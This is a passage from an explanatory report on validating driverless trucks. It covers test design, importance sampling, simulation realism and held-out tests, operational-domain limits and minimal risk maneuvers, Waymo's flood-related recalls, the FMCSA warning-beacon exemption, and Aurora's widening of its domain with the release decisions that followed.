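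These 20 tests should reveal any fault that depends on just two of the chosen values, such as poor detection at night when the stopped vehicle is half on the shoulder. They can easily miss a fault that needs three, such as one that occurs only when the road is wet, the light is low and the stopped vehicle is just past a curve. The six attributes produce 1,280 combinations of three values, and 20 tests can cover at most 400 of them. Covering all 1,280 takes 64 tests, which is still far fewer than the 4,096 needed to test every combination of all six attributes.

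Tests can also miss failures that occur between the chosen values. If they place a stopped vehicle 100, 200, 300 and 400 meters beyond a curve, the truck can pass every test and still fail at 150 meters.

Combinatorial tests also do not account for how often conditions occur. A set of 20 might contain as many downpours at night as dry afternoons. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that such results are not valid for judging a machine-learning system unless engineers add statistics about the place where it will work. Covering pairs is an efficient way to find faults, but the share of tests that pass does not measure how reliable the truck will be on the road.

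### Weighting results back to the road

To estimate how often a failure would occur on the road, engineers multiply the scenario's exposure by the truck's failure rate in it:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

Suppose a truck meets a stopped vehicle just past a blind curve once in a million miles, and it fails in 20 of 10,000 simulated runs:

(1 / 1,000,000) × (20 / 10,000) = 2 / 1,000,000,000

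The truck would fail in this way about twice in a billion miles, far too rarely for a small fleet to measure on the road.

With only 20 failures, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.1 failures per billion miles. Exposure, or how often a scenario occurs, is often much less certain. If a scenario never came up in the 4.5 million commercial miles that Aurora had logged by January 2026, it might occur once in 1.5 million miles or once in a billion, and the estimate of failures per mile would change by the same factor. Further simulation would not narrow that range, but crash records and traffic data might.

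A truck can have a low failure rate per mile and still miss its pass criterion for a scenario, because it may rarely meet that scenario. If the developer requires at least 999 successes in 1,000 encounters, a truck that fails in 20 of 10,000 encounters does not meet the requirement.

### Testing hard cases more often

The 10,000 simulated runs also have to resemble real encounters, and in most of those the stopped vehicle is easy to see. Engineers who choose runs at random therefore spend most of their computing time on easy cases. With importance sampling, they test hard cases more often than they occur and correct for it afterward by giving each run a weight:

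weight = share of real encounters / share of test runs

Suppose that 1 in 100 encounters is hard, perhaps because the vehicle is unlit and it is raining. The truck fails in 20% of the hard encounters and in none of the others. Among 10,000 random runs, about 100 are hard, and 20 of those fail. If engineers instead use 1,000 runs and make half of them hard, about 100 fail. Each hard run has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is:

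(100 × 0.02) / 1,000 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The answer is the same, but it took a tenth of the runs and gave engineers five times as many failures to study.

The method is fragile if engineers misjudge which cases are hard. Each easy run in this example has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, so one unexpected failure among them would almost double the estimate.

Aviation researchers use the same technique for collisions between aircraft. They make near collisions more common in simulation and then reweight the results, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains. Choosing a good way to bias the tests is difficult, but the cross-entropy method can improve the choice over several rounds. The paper cautions that these estimates do not guarantee how a system will perform, because the tests may not include every possible scenario.

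Farid, Schleede and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation*, tried a version of importance sampling at Zoox, a US robotaxi company, on 800,000 recorded scenarios covering about 50,000 miles. They simulated every scenario to get a true collision count for comparison, and found 1,300. A random tenth of the scenarios would therefore contain about 130 collisions.

The researchers trained a machine-learning model on 14 million ten-second recordings to fill in hidden parts of each one. In doing so, the model learned to represent similar scenarios in similar ways, which let the researchers sort scenarios into clusters, such as left turns blocked by a pedestrian. They trained an additional part of the model to predict how likely a collision was, using 80,000 recordings, half of which had led to simulated collisions. Finally, they sampled from all the clusters, but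 more often from the difficult ones.

Farid and colleagues found the most collisions when they ignored the clusters and picked only the scenarios with the highest predicted difficulty. But this method missed 8% of the clusters completely, a serious flaw for a developer that wants constant performance, because whole classes of scenarios would go untested. The combined method sampled every cluster well. It also lets engineers estimate the total number of collisions, so if they simulate a tenth of a cluster and find three, they can infer about 30 for the whole cluster.

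The count of 1,300 collisions is more useful for comparing one software version with another, because it does not predict crashes on the road. It amounts to about one collision every 38 miles, and Farid and colleagues acknowledge that some collisions in their training data were false, partly because the simulated vehicle departed from the recording.

### Modeling how often conditions occur together

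Weighting requires the frequency of whole combinations of conditions, which is harder to find than the frequency of each condition alone. In the earlier example, 5% of miles are rainy and 40% are dark. If rain and darkness are independent, 2% of miles are both. The share could be close to 5% if most of the rain falls at night, or close to zero if it nearly always falls by day.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, published in September 2026, proposes that engineers start with a structured list of everything in the domain and add the probability of each value. They then describe how the conditions depend on one another, such as summer usually being warmer than winter. An algorithm assigns each combination of conditions a probability that fits both the individual probabilities and the dependencies. Engineers don't have to fill in huge tables by hand, and they can recompute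 the model when the domain changes.

A program can then draw test cases in proportion to how often they should occur. Engineers can also use the model to calculate how many tests a given quality target and confidence level require, which helps them decide when to stop testing.

The paper demonstrates the method on automatic trains, which follow fixed tracks and meet less varied traffic than trucks do. The method's results also depend on the probabilities engineers enter. Tests drawn in realistic proportions contain few of the rare cases that daily driving fails to supply. A truck developer could take the real frequencies from such a model, test the hard cases more often, and use the frequencies to weight the results.

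### How realistic the simulation is

Engineers can miss a problem in simulation if the simulator leaves out something that confuses real sensors. Aurora's 2020 account gives the example of vehicle exhaust on a cold, rainy day in Pittsburgh, which an early version of its software might have mistaken for an obstacle and braked for. Engineers used real recordings to teach the system to ignore exhaust, and Aurora acknowledged that dust, smog and pollen were also difficult to simulate.

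Simulated sensor data has since become more detailed. Yuan's *Solving the Autonomous Trucking Validation Challenge* explains how PlusAI uses video-generating AI models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. One model turns a recording of a clear day into the same scene at night, in rain or with glare. Another continues a real recording differently, perhaps with a car cutting in, and keeps the scene consistent for 20 to 30 seconds. At 65 mph, a truck covers roughly 580 to 870 meters in that time, which is enough to detect an obstacle and stop. Engineers still have to measure separately how far a lidar can detect objects in rain and how well the tires grip, because realistic video does not establish either.

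Simulated people can be unrealistic too. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how simulated road users behave, how they move and how often different situations occur. A simulated driver might swerve toward the truck for no reason or turn more sharply than a real car could. A developer might then train its truck to handle these unrealistic maneuvers but not the mistakes real drivers make, such as braking late because they are looking at their phones.

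The most direct check is to run the same test in simulation and with a real truck, then compare the distance at which the truck detects the obstacle, the path it follows and whether it passes the test. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, combines the two settings by driving a real truck on a closed track while a simulator adds virtual traffic to what its sensors detect. Urtasun describes this approach in *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*. The brakes and tires are real, but hitting a virtual vehicle hurts no one. Engineers can then repeat the whole run in simulation and measure how far the virtual truck's path differs from the real one.

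PlusAI is working to make synthetic images resemble real camera images, though Yuan gives no score for how closely they match. Waymo calibrates its simulator with data collected during development, according to Kusano.

Developers who report an overall realism score for a simulator need to explain what they compared. A simulated truck that follows the real one's path almost exactly on a dry track may be far off on a wet downgrade. Agreement on passes and failures can also be misleading. If a real truck passes 99 of 100 tests and the simulator predicts that it will pass all of them, the simulator is right 99% of the time but misses the only failure.

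### Tests that demand too much or too little

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, warn that many tests designed to be difficult are impossible to pass. Suppose a truck is traveling at 65 mph on a wet road when a stopped car comes into view 100 meters ahead, with cones on both sides. Under the earlier braking assumptions, the truck will still be going about 46 mph when it hits the car. Even a perfect driver would fail a test that simply required no collision. Engineers could instead check whether the truck braked as hard as it could, and whether it should have been going slower before the curve.

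A test can also be too easy. Li and colleagues give the example of a vehicle approaching a green light at a speed and distance that let it drive straight through. Passing this test does not distinguish careful driving from reckless driving, because the vehicle never has to change what it is doing.

A driving system can pass a hard test case and still fail an easier one, so engineers who save time by testing only the hardest case that is still possible can miss failures. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving systems in simulation, four built from separate modules and four based on end-to-end AI. They varied how far away the other vehicles were during merges, lane changes and intersection crossings. All four AI systems failed some easier cases after passing harder ones. In the types of scenario where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. One of the modular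 systems had the same problem in 3.9% of lane-change tests.

One AI system merged ahead of a vehicle that was 35 meters from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 meters from the merge point, the system waited, although the second vehicle should not have affected its decision. The systems tested were not commercial trucks, and a well-developed product may be more consistent. But a developer should demonstrate that consistency before skipping the easier tests, especially if its software relies heavily on machine learning.

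### Averages and hidden tests

A pass rate combined across many tests can hide poor performance in one class of scenarios, just as an average over miles can. A truck that passes 999,900 of a million tests has a pass rate of 99.99%, but if all 100 failures come from a class with 200 tests, the truck fails half the tests in that class. Aurora reports that its early 2026 software release went through more than four million tests, but the total does not show how many tests each class received or how the truck performed in each class.

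Comparing totals between software versions has the same problem. Aurora's *Virtual Testing* (2020) describes repeating the same tests after every code change and judging a new version better if it passes more of them. A version that passes 50 more cut-in tests but 10 fewer stopped-vehicle tests passes 40 more overall, even though it is worse at avoiding stopped vehicles.

Repeating the same tests can also lead engineers to tune the software to them, even unintentionally, because they study each failure and adjust the software until it passes. After enough rounds, the truck may handle a stopped vehicle at the tested distances but still fail at distances in between.

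Held-out tests can reveal whether the engineers have fitted the software to familiar tests. The developer keeps some tests from the engineers who improve the software and runs them only when a version is ready. If the truck passes 99.9% of the familiar tests in a class but only 97% of the held-out ones, the engineers have probably fitted the software to the familiar ones. Farid and colleagues took a similar precaution by evaluating their difficulty model only on scenarios they had not used to train it.

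The developer has to test the truck on events kept out of development entirely, including every variation of them. If engineers build 50 simulations from one stalled car and set aside ten for testing, those ten will be nearly the same as the 40 used in development, so passing them is weaker evidence that the truck can handle an unfamiliar event.

Tests chosen by people outside the company would be harder still to tune for. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a method, intended for evaluators as well as developers, for selecting test cases and comparing automated systems with real human behavior. But once engineers have changed the software to fix a failure in any hidden test, that test is no longer hidden, and they need a new one to check whether the fix works beyond that case.

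## Keeping the truck inside its domain on the road

A truck that passes every test in moderate rain may still fail in a cloudburst. Test results apply only to conditions like those in the tests, so the developer has to keep the truck within those conditions. The developer can check conditions when software plans the route, before the truck leaves, and then continuously while the truck drives.

### Before departure and on the map

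Before a trip, the operator compares the forecast with the domain's weather limits, such as the 35 mph maximum for gusts at Aurora's 2025 launch. The forecast has to cover the whole drive. Fort Worth to El Paso takes more than nine hours at 65 mph, so a truck that leaves at noon needs a forecast for West Texas that evening. If the wind is likely to exceed the limit, the truck leaves later or a human drives it.

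"Likely" also has to be defined as a probability. Suppose forecasters put the chance of gusts above 35 mph at 10%. Whether the truck should go depends on what it can do if the gusts arrive. A developer might accept that chance on a road with an exit every two miles but refuse it on one with no exit for 20 miles.

The operator also checks the truck and makes sure that its load and trailer are inside the domain. If an inspection of the brakes, tires, lights and sensors finds a fault, the truck stays for repair. Aurora runs its trucks between terminals partly because this lets it control inspections and maintenance at both ends. Washer fluid matters too, because the sensor-cleaning system uses it.

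Routes are easier to check than weather because roads change less. Aurora's software prohibits autonomous driving outside the domain and restricts routes by features such as road speed, road type and traffic-control devices. If a crash closes the interstate and the only detour uses a road outside the domain, the truck must wait, or a human must come and drive it. A developer can avoid some of these delays by testing and approving likely detours in advance.

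Maps also go out of date. When one of Aurora's trucks detects a closed lane, the company can update its map and share the change with the rest of the fleet. The truck that detects the closure gets no such warning and has to rely on its sensors.

### While the truck is driving

Aurora's perception system constantly assesses the range and quality of the signals its sensors receive. The company also uses what it calls triggers to detect out-of-domain conditions that no written restriction covers.

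Wind is hard to measure from a moving truck. When a truck drives at 65 mph in a 25 mph crosswind, the air hits it at about 70 mph from 21 degrees to one side of straight ahead. A 3-degree error in measuring that direction changes the crosswind estimate by about 3.4 mph, which is a large error if the truck's crosswind limit is 25 mph. A developer could combine the sensor reading with reports from roadside weather stations and with how hard the truck has to steer to hold its lane. If the wind exceeds the limit, the truck can slow down at once to reduce the side force, then leave the highway.

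Cameras and lidar can detect snow or standing water on the road, so the truck can slow down or stop before reaching it. They give much less information about how slippery the surface is or how deep the water is.

### A dust storm, step by step

Aurora's design for poor visibility works in stages, which a dust storm on the way to Phoenix could set off one after another.

1. **Detect the problem.** The perception system registers that the sensors' range or signal quality has dropped. The dust may be on the lenses or in the air, so nozzles blast each lens with high-pressure air and washer fluid, which takes a fraction of a second. If the range recovers, the truck carries on.
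2. **Slow down.** If cleaning does not restore enough range for normal driving, the truck reduces its speed. By the earlier stopping-distance formula, a truck that can detect obstacles only 60 meters ahead on a dry road should drive no faster than about 45 mph.
3. **Leave the road.** If the dust takes conditions outside the domain, the truck heads for a preferred exit or the shoulder, where it can wait out the storm. The system also alerts a remote assistance specialist.

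Aurora published this description before its first driverless trips, so it is evidence of what the company intended, not of how its trucks have behaved in dust.

### Choosing where to stop

An exit is usually a better place to stop than a shoulder because it takes the truck away from fast traffic. A trailer can be 8.5 feet wide and a typical interstate shoulder is 10 feet wide, which leaves about 18 inches between the trailer and the lane. A driver who drifts slightly to the right can hit the trailer at full speed, and this is more likely in dust. Merging back from the shoulder is also risky, because a loaded truck that accelerates at 0.3 m/s² needs about 80 seconds and a kilometer of road to reach 55 mph, while cars come up behind it at 70 mph.

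But an exit may be too far away. A truck going 45 mph needs four more minutes in the dust to reach an exit three miles ahead, while it could stop on the shoulder in less than half a minute. Developers can mark good stopping places on the map in advance, such as rest areas, exits with room for a tractor-trailer, and wide shoulders that approaching drivers can see from a distance. The software also needs to account for other trucks, since one storm could send ten of them to the same exit.

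Engineers call the drive to the stopping place a minimal risk maneuver. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* warns that neither this maneuver nor the minimal risk condition it leads to is automatically safe. A vehicle that brakes without regard to its surroundings may come to a stable stop and still cause a crash. Several of the same researchers earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the vehicles braked and how quickly the following one reacted, and judged the maneuver unsafe under their assumptions.

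### What remote assistance can decide

Calling a person for help whenever the truck reaches the edge of its domain can be dangerous. The same paper gives the example of an automated vehicle that reaches a construction site outside its domain and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle, and the automated system is in conditions its developer never designed it for. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and be struck from behind.

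One proposal is to draw the boundary according to where the vehicle can reach an adequate minimal risk condition with or without a remote operator's help. Developers can't guarantee a reliable wireless connection everywhere, but this rule doesn't require them to, because the vehicle can always stop acceptably without one. For a truck, the rule could exclude a long bridge with no shoulder whenever thick dust or fog is likely, even though the bridge is easy to cross in clear weather.

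The rule also limits what a remote assistant should be able to approve. In Aurora's design, the truck often begins moving toward a minimal risk condition when a trigger alerts the assistant, so it need not wait for an answer. The assistant could reasonably confirm that a storm has passed, keep the truck parked or send someone to it. But approving the truck to continue through dust outside its domain would recreate the construction-site problem.

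### How sensitive the alarms should be

If an alarm comes too late, the truck keeps driving in conditions where nobody has shown that it is safe. If the alarm is too sensitive, the truck stops for no reason, perhaps on a narrow shoulder. Suppose a fleet meets dust too thick for its domain ten times in 10,000 hours, and the developer can choose between two settings:

| Average result over 10,000 hours | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
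|---|---|---|
| Dust storms detected in time | 9.9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Needless stops | 100 | 10 |

The sensitive alarm detects 0.9 more storms and causes 90 more needless stops. It is the better choice only if missing a storm is more than about 100 times as dangerous as a needless stop. That may be true where the truck can pull into a rest area but not where it would have to stop on a narrow shoulder in heavy traffic, so the best setting can vary along the route. To estimate the ratio, a developer needs crash data for trucks stopped in each kind of place.

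The sensitive alarm also triggers needless stops, about ten of every 11. Remote assistants who see that many false alarms may start approving departures out of habit.

Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms, but a truck at 65 mph covers about 290 meters in ten seconds. A staged response is a sensible compromise. The truck slows down at the first sign of trouble, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and stops only if the problem persists. Setting a higher threshold for speeding up again also helps. A truck that slows when its detection range drops below 120 meters might wait until the range is back above 150, so that it doesn't keep braking and accelerating as the dust drifts past.

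### When conditions change faster than the truck can leave

The truck has to start leaving before it reaches the limit of what it can handle. How early depends on how quickly conditions are getting worse and how long the truck needs to reach a stopping place:

range at which to leave = lowest range the truck can handle + loss of range per minute × minutes needed to stop

Suppose the truck needs a detection range of at least 60 meters to drive safely at 45 mph, and the range is falling by 20 meters a minute. If the exit is four minutes away, the truck has to head for it when the range is still 140 meters. If it can stop on the shoulder in half a minute, it can wait until the range is 70 meters.

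A wall of dust reaches the truck too soon for it to get to an exit. If the dust moves toward the truck at 30 mph while the truck drives at 65, the gap closes at 95 mph. A truck that recognizes the dust 400 meters ahead has about nine seconds before they meet, enough to slow gently to 45 mph. The developer therefore has to make sure the truck can drive in thick dust for as long as it takes to pull over. If it can't, the operator should keep it off the route whenever such storms are likely.

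A truck's cameras, radar and lidar don't measure road friction directly. The truck can estimate grip from how much its wheels slip when it brakes or accelerates, but this method provides little information at a steady speed. If ice cut its deceleration to 1 m/s², a truck at 65 mph would need about 440 meters to stop, compared with 120 on a dry road, so it needs to detect the ice before it has to brake for an obstacle such as a stalled car.

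Developers therefore have to rely on indirect signs of ice. The truck could treat any wet bridge as icy when the air is within a few degrees of freezing, though this will cause many false alarms because most wet bridges at those temperatures are not icy. It could also share reports of wheel slip with the trucks behind it.

### Waymo's robotaxis and floodwater

Water depth is just as hard to judge, because a flooded road can look much the same under two inches of water as under two feet. The best-documented recent failure to avoid such conditions involved Waymo's robotaxis, not trucks.

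On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

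Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, all of which it owned. It described the defect as a tendency on higher-speed roads to "slow but not stop" for a potentially impassable flooded lane. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank, but the filing does show that detecting the hazard wasn't enough. A truck developer has to test whether the truck stops for a hazard as well as whether its sensors detect it.

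As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation on the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. Some of those conditions must have been within the approved scope until then, so Waymo had drawn the boundary too widely and had also failed to stop the car. The permanent remedy was still in development. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

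The interim remedy did not prevent another failure. On May 20, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo monitors flash-flood alerts from the National Weather Service, but according to Transport Topics, the car reached the water before the service had issued any. A control that relies on official alerts can't protect a vehicle from a flood that forms before the alert arrives.

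Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been on hold since April. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* adds Nashville to the list. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather.

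Waymo resumed its San Antonio robotaxi service in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) lists the changes as faster heavy-rain alerts, better detection of floodwater, and software that adjusts the car's navigation. Waymo opened the service to all riders in October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

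Flooding disrupted robotaxis again in November, this time in the San Francisco Bay Area. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one robotaxi that temporarily blocked a flooded intersection and another that sat disabled on a flooded street. Waymo suspended service until conditions improved. The first car may have stopped to avoid the water, which the San Antonio car failed to do, but it still got in the way of other traffic.

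Waymo had a similar problem with road works. In an earlier recall in 2026, NHTSA described software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo again restricted where its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix. It resumed freeway trips in the summer but filed another recall in November after cars drove into closed freeway lanes, as Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports. Restricting the domain protects people only while the restriction lasts, so before lifting it the developer has to show that the underlying problem is fixed.

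Aurora's trucks use different software and spend most of their time on highways, so Waymo's record doesn't show how often they would drive into floodwater. But Waymo's flooding defect affected higher-speed roads, where freight trucks do most of their driving.

### Warning other drivers about a stopped truck

A driverless truck that stops on the shoulder has nobody to set out the warning devices that alert other drivers. Federal rules require a truck driver to switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, place these devices, usually three reflective triangles. On an ordinary two-way road, one goes about 10 feet from the truck toward approaching traffic, and the other two go about 100 feet away, one in each direction.

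Aurora instead uses flashing amber beacons mounted high on each side of the cab. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, denied a request from Aurora and Waymo to use beacons in place of triangles (FMCSA, 2024). Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* quotes the agency's objection that the plan "lacks necessary monitoring controls". Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 after the agency granted a temporary waiver.

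In October 2026, FMCSA granted Aurora and other companies that run Level 4 trucks a five-year exemption, which lasts until October 7, 2031. The conditions partly address the earlier concern about monitoring. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the beacons must be on within five minutes of a stop, and that companies must report crashes within five days and file annual reports.

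FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) describes the evidence in Aurora's application. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 34 trucks with beacons drove more than 500,000 miles under the waiver, with the beacons on for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no malfunctions and no collisions involving a truck that had stopped on the road with its beacons on. It also submitted two studies from 2022, one by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, sponsored by Waymo, and one by Aurora.

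The hours matter more than the mileage, because beacons can prevent a collision only while the truck is stopped. By the rule of three, ten hours without a collision rule out only rates above about one every 3.3 hours, which is far too weak to show that beacons work as well as triangles. Most of the case for equal safety must therefore come from the two studies, and companies with an interest in the result paid for or wrote both.

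The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued that this research did not cover the full range of curves, hills, weather, trailer types and equipment failures. It also asked how beacons would work if the truck was on its side or the lights failed. CDLLife published a comment from the owner of a three-truck fleet, who pointed out that triangles need no power and stay visible after a total electrical failure. Truck safety groups objected too, while the American Trucking Associations and several state associations supported the exemption. A cargo van driver has challenged the earlier waivers in court, but in early October the judges declined to suspend them while the case continued.

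FMCSA replied that triangles can also fall over, and that drivers may place them incorrectly or be too badly hurt to place them at all. It had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often. The reply reasonably answers the claim that triangles always work, but a lack of data doesn't show that the two are equally safe. Beacons have one clear advantage, since nobody has to walk along a highway to set them up.

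Curves and hills are the strongest reason to doubt that cab-mounted beacons can replace warning triangles. A driver who stops just beyond the crest of a hill can carry a triangle back to where approaching traffic will see it, but a beacon stays on the cab, where the hill may hide it. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping such places off the truck's list of preferred stops, though a truck with a serious fault may not be able to reach one.

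Arizona's transportation department advises drivers who pull over in a dust storm to turn off all their lights, because drivers behind them may follow the lights off the road and hit the parked vehicle. A driverless truck stopped on the shoulder would have its beacons flashing, which is another reason for it to leave the highway before stopping.

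## Widening the domain to night, dust, rain and new routes

Keeping a truck out of conditions it can't handle is safe but expensive. Bad weather of all kinds constrained Aurora's driverless operation in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The figure can be this high in a mostly sunny state because a long trip needs acceptable weather along the whole route. Suppose each of the ten 60-mile stretches between Fort Worth and El Paso has an independent 5% chance of weather outside the domain. The chance that at least one stretch is closed is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real storms often cover neighboring stretches together, which lowers this chance, but excluding even uncommon weather from the domain can still keep a truck parked often.

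Aurora expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. If weather stopped them 40% of the time and they earned nothing while parked, the company would lose up to $32 million of that. In 2025, its revenue was $3 million and it used $581 million in operating cash. Customers also want trucks that run at all hours. Value Truck, for example, plans to use Aurora's trucks for round-the-clock capacity on the routes to Laredo and Phoenix.

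All of this gives Aurora a strong reason to widen its domain quickly, and a developer in a hurry may set easier pass criteria or test for less time. But Aurora reduced its driverless fleet in early 2026, partly to free trucks for validating new routes, which suggests it was willing to give up some driverless freight in the short term for that validation.

### What a new condition reopens

When a developer adds a condition to the domain, engineers have to identify which claims in the safety case depend on something the new condition changes. Rain changes how well the tires grip, how far the sensors can detect objects and how other people drive. It also creates new hazards, such as spray from a passing truck that hides the car in front for a few seconds. The claims that the truck can stop within its detection range and pull over safely therefore need new evidence. Rain doesn't affect the accuracy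 of the lane map, so the existing evidence for that claim still applies.

Other changes affect different parts of the evidence:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that mostly carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Night | Camera performance, unlit people and vehicles, how often other drivers are tired or drunk | Braking, maps, most lidar results |
| Rain | Braking, the range of every sensor, spray, other drivers' behavior | Maps, most tests of mechanical faults |
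| New route | Maps, ramps, grades, stopping places, how often each scenario occurs | Braking and detection in weather already tested |
| New truck | Braking, turning, sensor positions, processing delay, hardware faults | Maps, traffic data, the list of scenarios |

Engineers should be able to explain why each piece of old evidence still applies. Most lidar results carry over to night because a lidar supplies its own light. Engineers have no comparable reason to expect camera results to carry over.

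A software change can require engineers to re-examine evidence for conditions that were already in the domain. In the letter that announced driving in rain, Aurora also reported that it was adopting a new vision model that performs better and needs less computing power. After such a change, engineers have to repeat the old perception tests as well as run the new ones.

### How the combinations multiply

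A domain that includes day and night, open road and work zones, and level road and downgrades has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of conditions. If all eight are dry, adding rain creates eight more, from a level, open road in daytime rain to a work zone on a wet downgrade at night. In general, adding one value to an attribute adds as many combinations as the other attributes already have. Each later addition therefore takes more testing in a wider domain.

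Testing night and rain separately does not show how the truck will perform on a rainy night, which only a test in both conditions together can reveal. As an invented example, suppose the truck detects the hardest-to-detect object at 200 meters on a dry day, 180 meters on a dry night and 160 meters in daytime rain. If the two losses multiplied, the range on a rainy night would be 200 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 144 meters. With the wet braking value used earlier, the truck could then drive at about 57 mph and still stop in time. But headlights reflecting off the wet road might cut the actual range to 110 meters, and a truck doing 57 mph would then hit a stalled car at about 29 mph.

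Aurora's releases show how quickly the combinations build up. The last column of this table multiplies the number of light conditions, weather types and corridors by four, to allow for work zones and downgrades:

| Date | What Aurora added to driverless service | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Dallas–Houston, by day | 4 |
| July 2025 | Night | 8 |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, with dust storms | 32 |
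| Early 2026 | Rain, fog, heavy wind, and the routes to and from Phoenix | 120 |
| March 2026 | Dallas–Laredo | 160 |

The count is crude because it treats dust storms as equally relevant in Houston and El Paso and omits combinations such as rain with heavy wind. Still, it grew 40-fold in less than a year, though each release sounds modest.

### What each release had to validate

The first release needed evidence for one corridor in daylight. In July 2025, Aurora validated driving at night, earlier than it had expected, and estimated that this more than doubled the potential use of each truck. The corridor was the same, so the maps and braking results could carry over. Aurora mainly needed new evidence that the truck could detect people, animals and debris in the dark from far enough away.

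In October 2025, the route to El Paso added about 600 miles of road and a new hazard, dust storms. Aurora had to validate how the truck slows down and leaves the highway when dust cuts visibility. In an example Aurora published, its combined sensors detected objects through dense dust at twice the range of its cameras. On a dry road, doubling the detection range from 30 to 60 meters raises the safe speed only from about 30 mph to about 45 mph.

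Aurora opened this route westbound only and was still validating the return trip. The return trip is a different drive on the same highway because every climb in one direction is a descent in the other. El Paso is roughly 3,000 feet higher than Fort Worth, so a loaded truck has more downhill driving on the way back. The ramps and the direction of the low sun also differ.

Aurora had planned the next release for January 2026 and announced it on February 11. Aurora (2026) reports that the software went through more than four million tests before being cleared. If Aurora had spread them evenly over the 120 combinations and the 37 crash types in NHTSA's typology, each pairing would have received about 900 tests. By the rule of three, 900 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 300. Aurora probably did not spread its tests evenly, and it had good reason to concentrate on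 the dangerous cases, but with this many conditions, even four million tests can leave some with few tests.

Aurora had only just begun supervised trips between Dallas and Laredo when the same announcement listed the route among the ten in its tripled driverless network. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) dates the route's driverless validation to the end of March, within six weeks of the first supervised runs. The route also took the trucks through traffic in Waco, Austin and San Antonio. By May, Aurora counted 12 routes, but its trucks were still supervised on the two between Dallas and Oklahoma City.

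The second-generation trucks of July 2026 have new software, a new computer, a different tractor (the International LT) and a new long-range lidar. Aurora (2026) rates the lidar at one kilometer, about twice the range of its predecessor. A truck traveling at 65 mph takes about 34 seconds to cover one kilometer. The longer range could improve performance in many classes at once, but a new tractor may brake and steer differently, and moving a sensor changes its blind spots. Aurora tested the new hardware on roads, on a track and in a laboratory.

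One of the first jobs for these trucks was hauling sand for oil and gas wells between Midland and Monahans in West Texas. The 60-mile route is mostly on Interstate 20, with some surface streets. Aurora reported that validating the sand trailer took "minimal integration work". If the truck comes back empty after delivering the sand, engineers would need results for both a heavy load and an empty trailer that crosswinds can push around.

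Aurora also planned to validate more severe rain and the "full spectrum of complex construction scenarios" on its highway routes, extending a domain that already included rain and work zones. It has since been testing its trucks, with a supervisor on board, at weigh stations and truck-stop fueling areas, where traffic is slow but people are on foot.

### Deciding to release

Before a release, the developer has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The people deciding need the new hazards, the results for each scenario class, the safety-case claims that engineers have reopened, and a list of remaining problems. Aurora's Safety Review Board takes part in this review, and the company's process lets it either fix an unresolved risk or accept it.

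Some risk is unavoidable, because no truck is perfectly safe and fixing one weakness can create another. But whether a risk is acceptable depends on how many miles the fleet drives. The truck in the earlier example fails to handle a stopped vehicle past a blind curve twice in a billion miles. Aurora reported that the driverless trucks it runs for the carrier Werner were on pace for about 225,000 miles a year each. At that rate, 25 trucks would have this failure about once in 90 years, while the 30,000 trucks Aurora wants by 2030 would have it more than 13 times a year.

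A sensible risk acceptance would therefore name a fleet size and a date at which the board has to decide again. Otherwise, a risk the company accepted for a pilot may stay in place after the fleet has grown a thousandfold. This will soon matter for Aurora. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that in late October 2026 the company had just over 20 driverless trucks built and about to join the fleet, and expected 200 in operation by the end of the year. The acceptance would also state who bears the risk, since a small total risk can fall mostly on road workers or stranded motorists.

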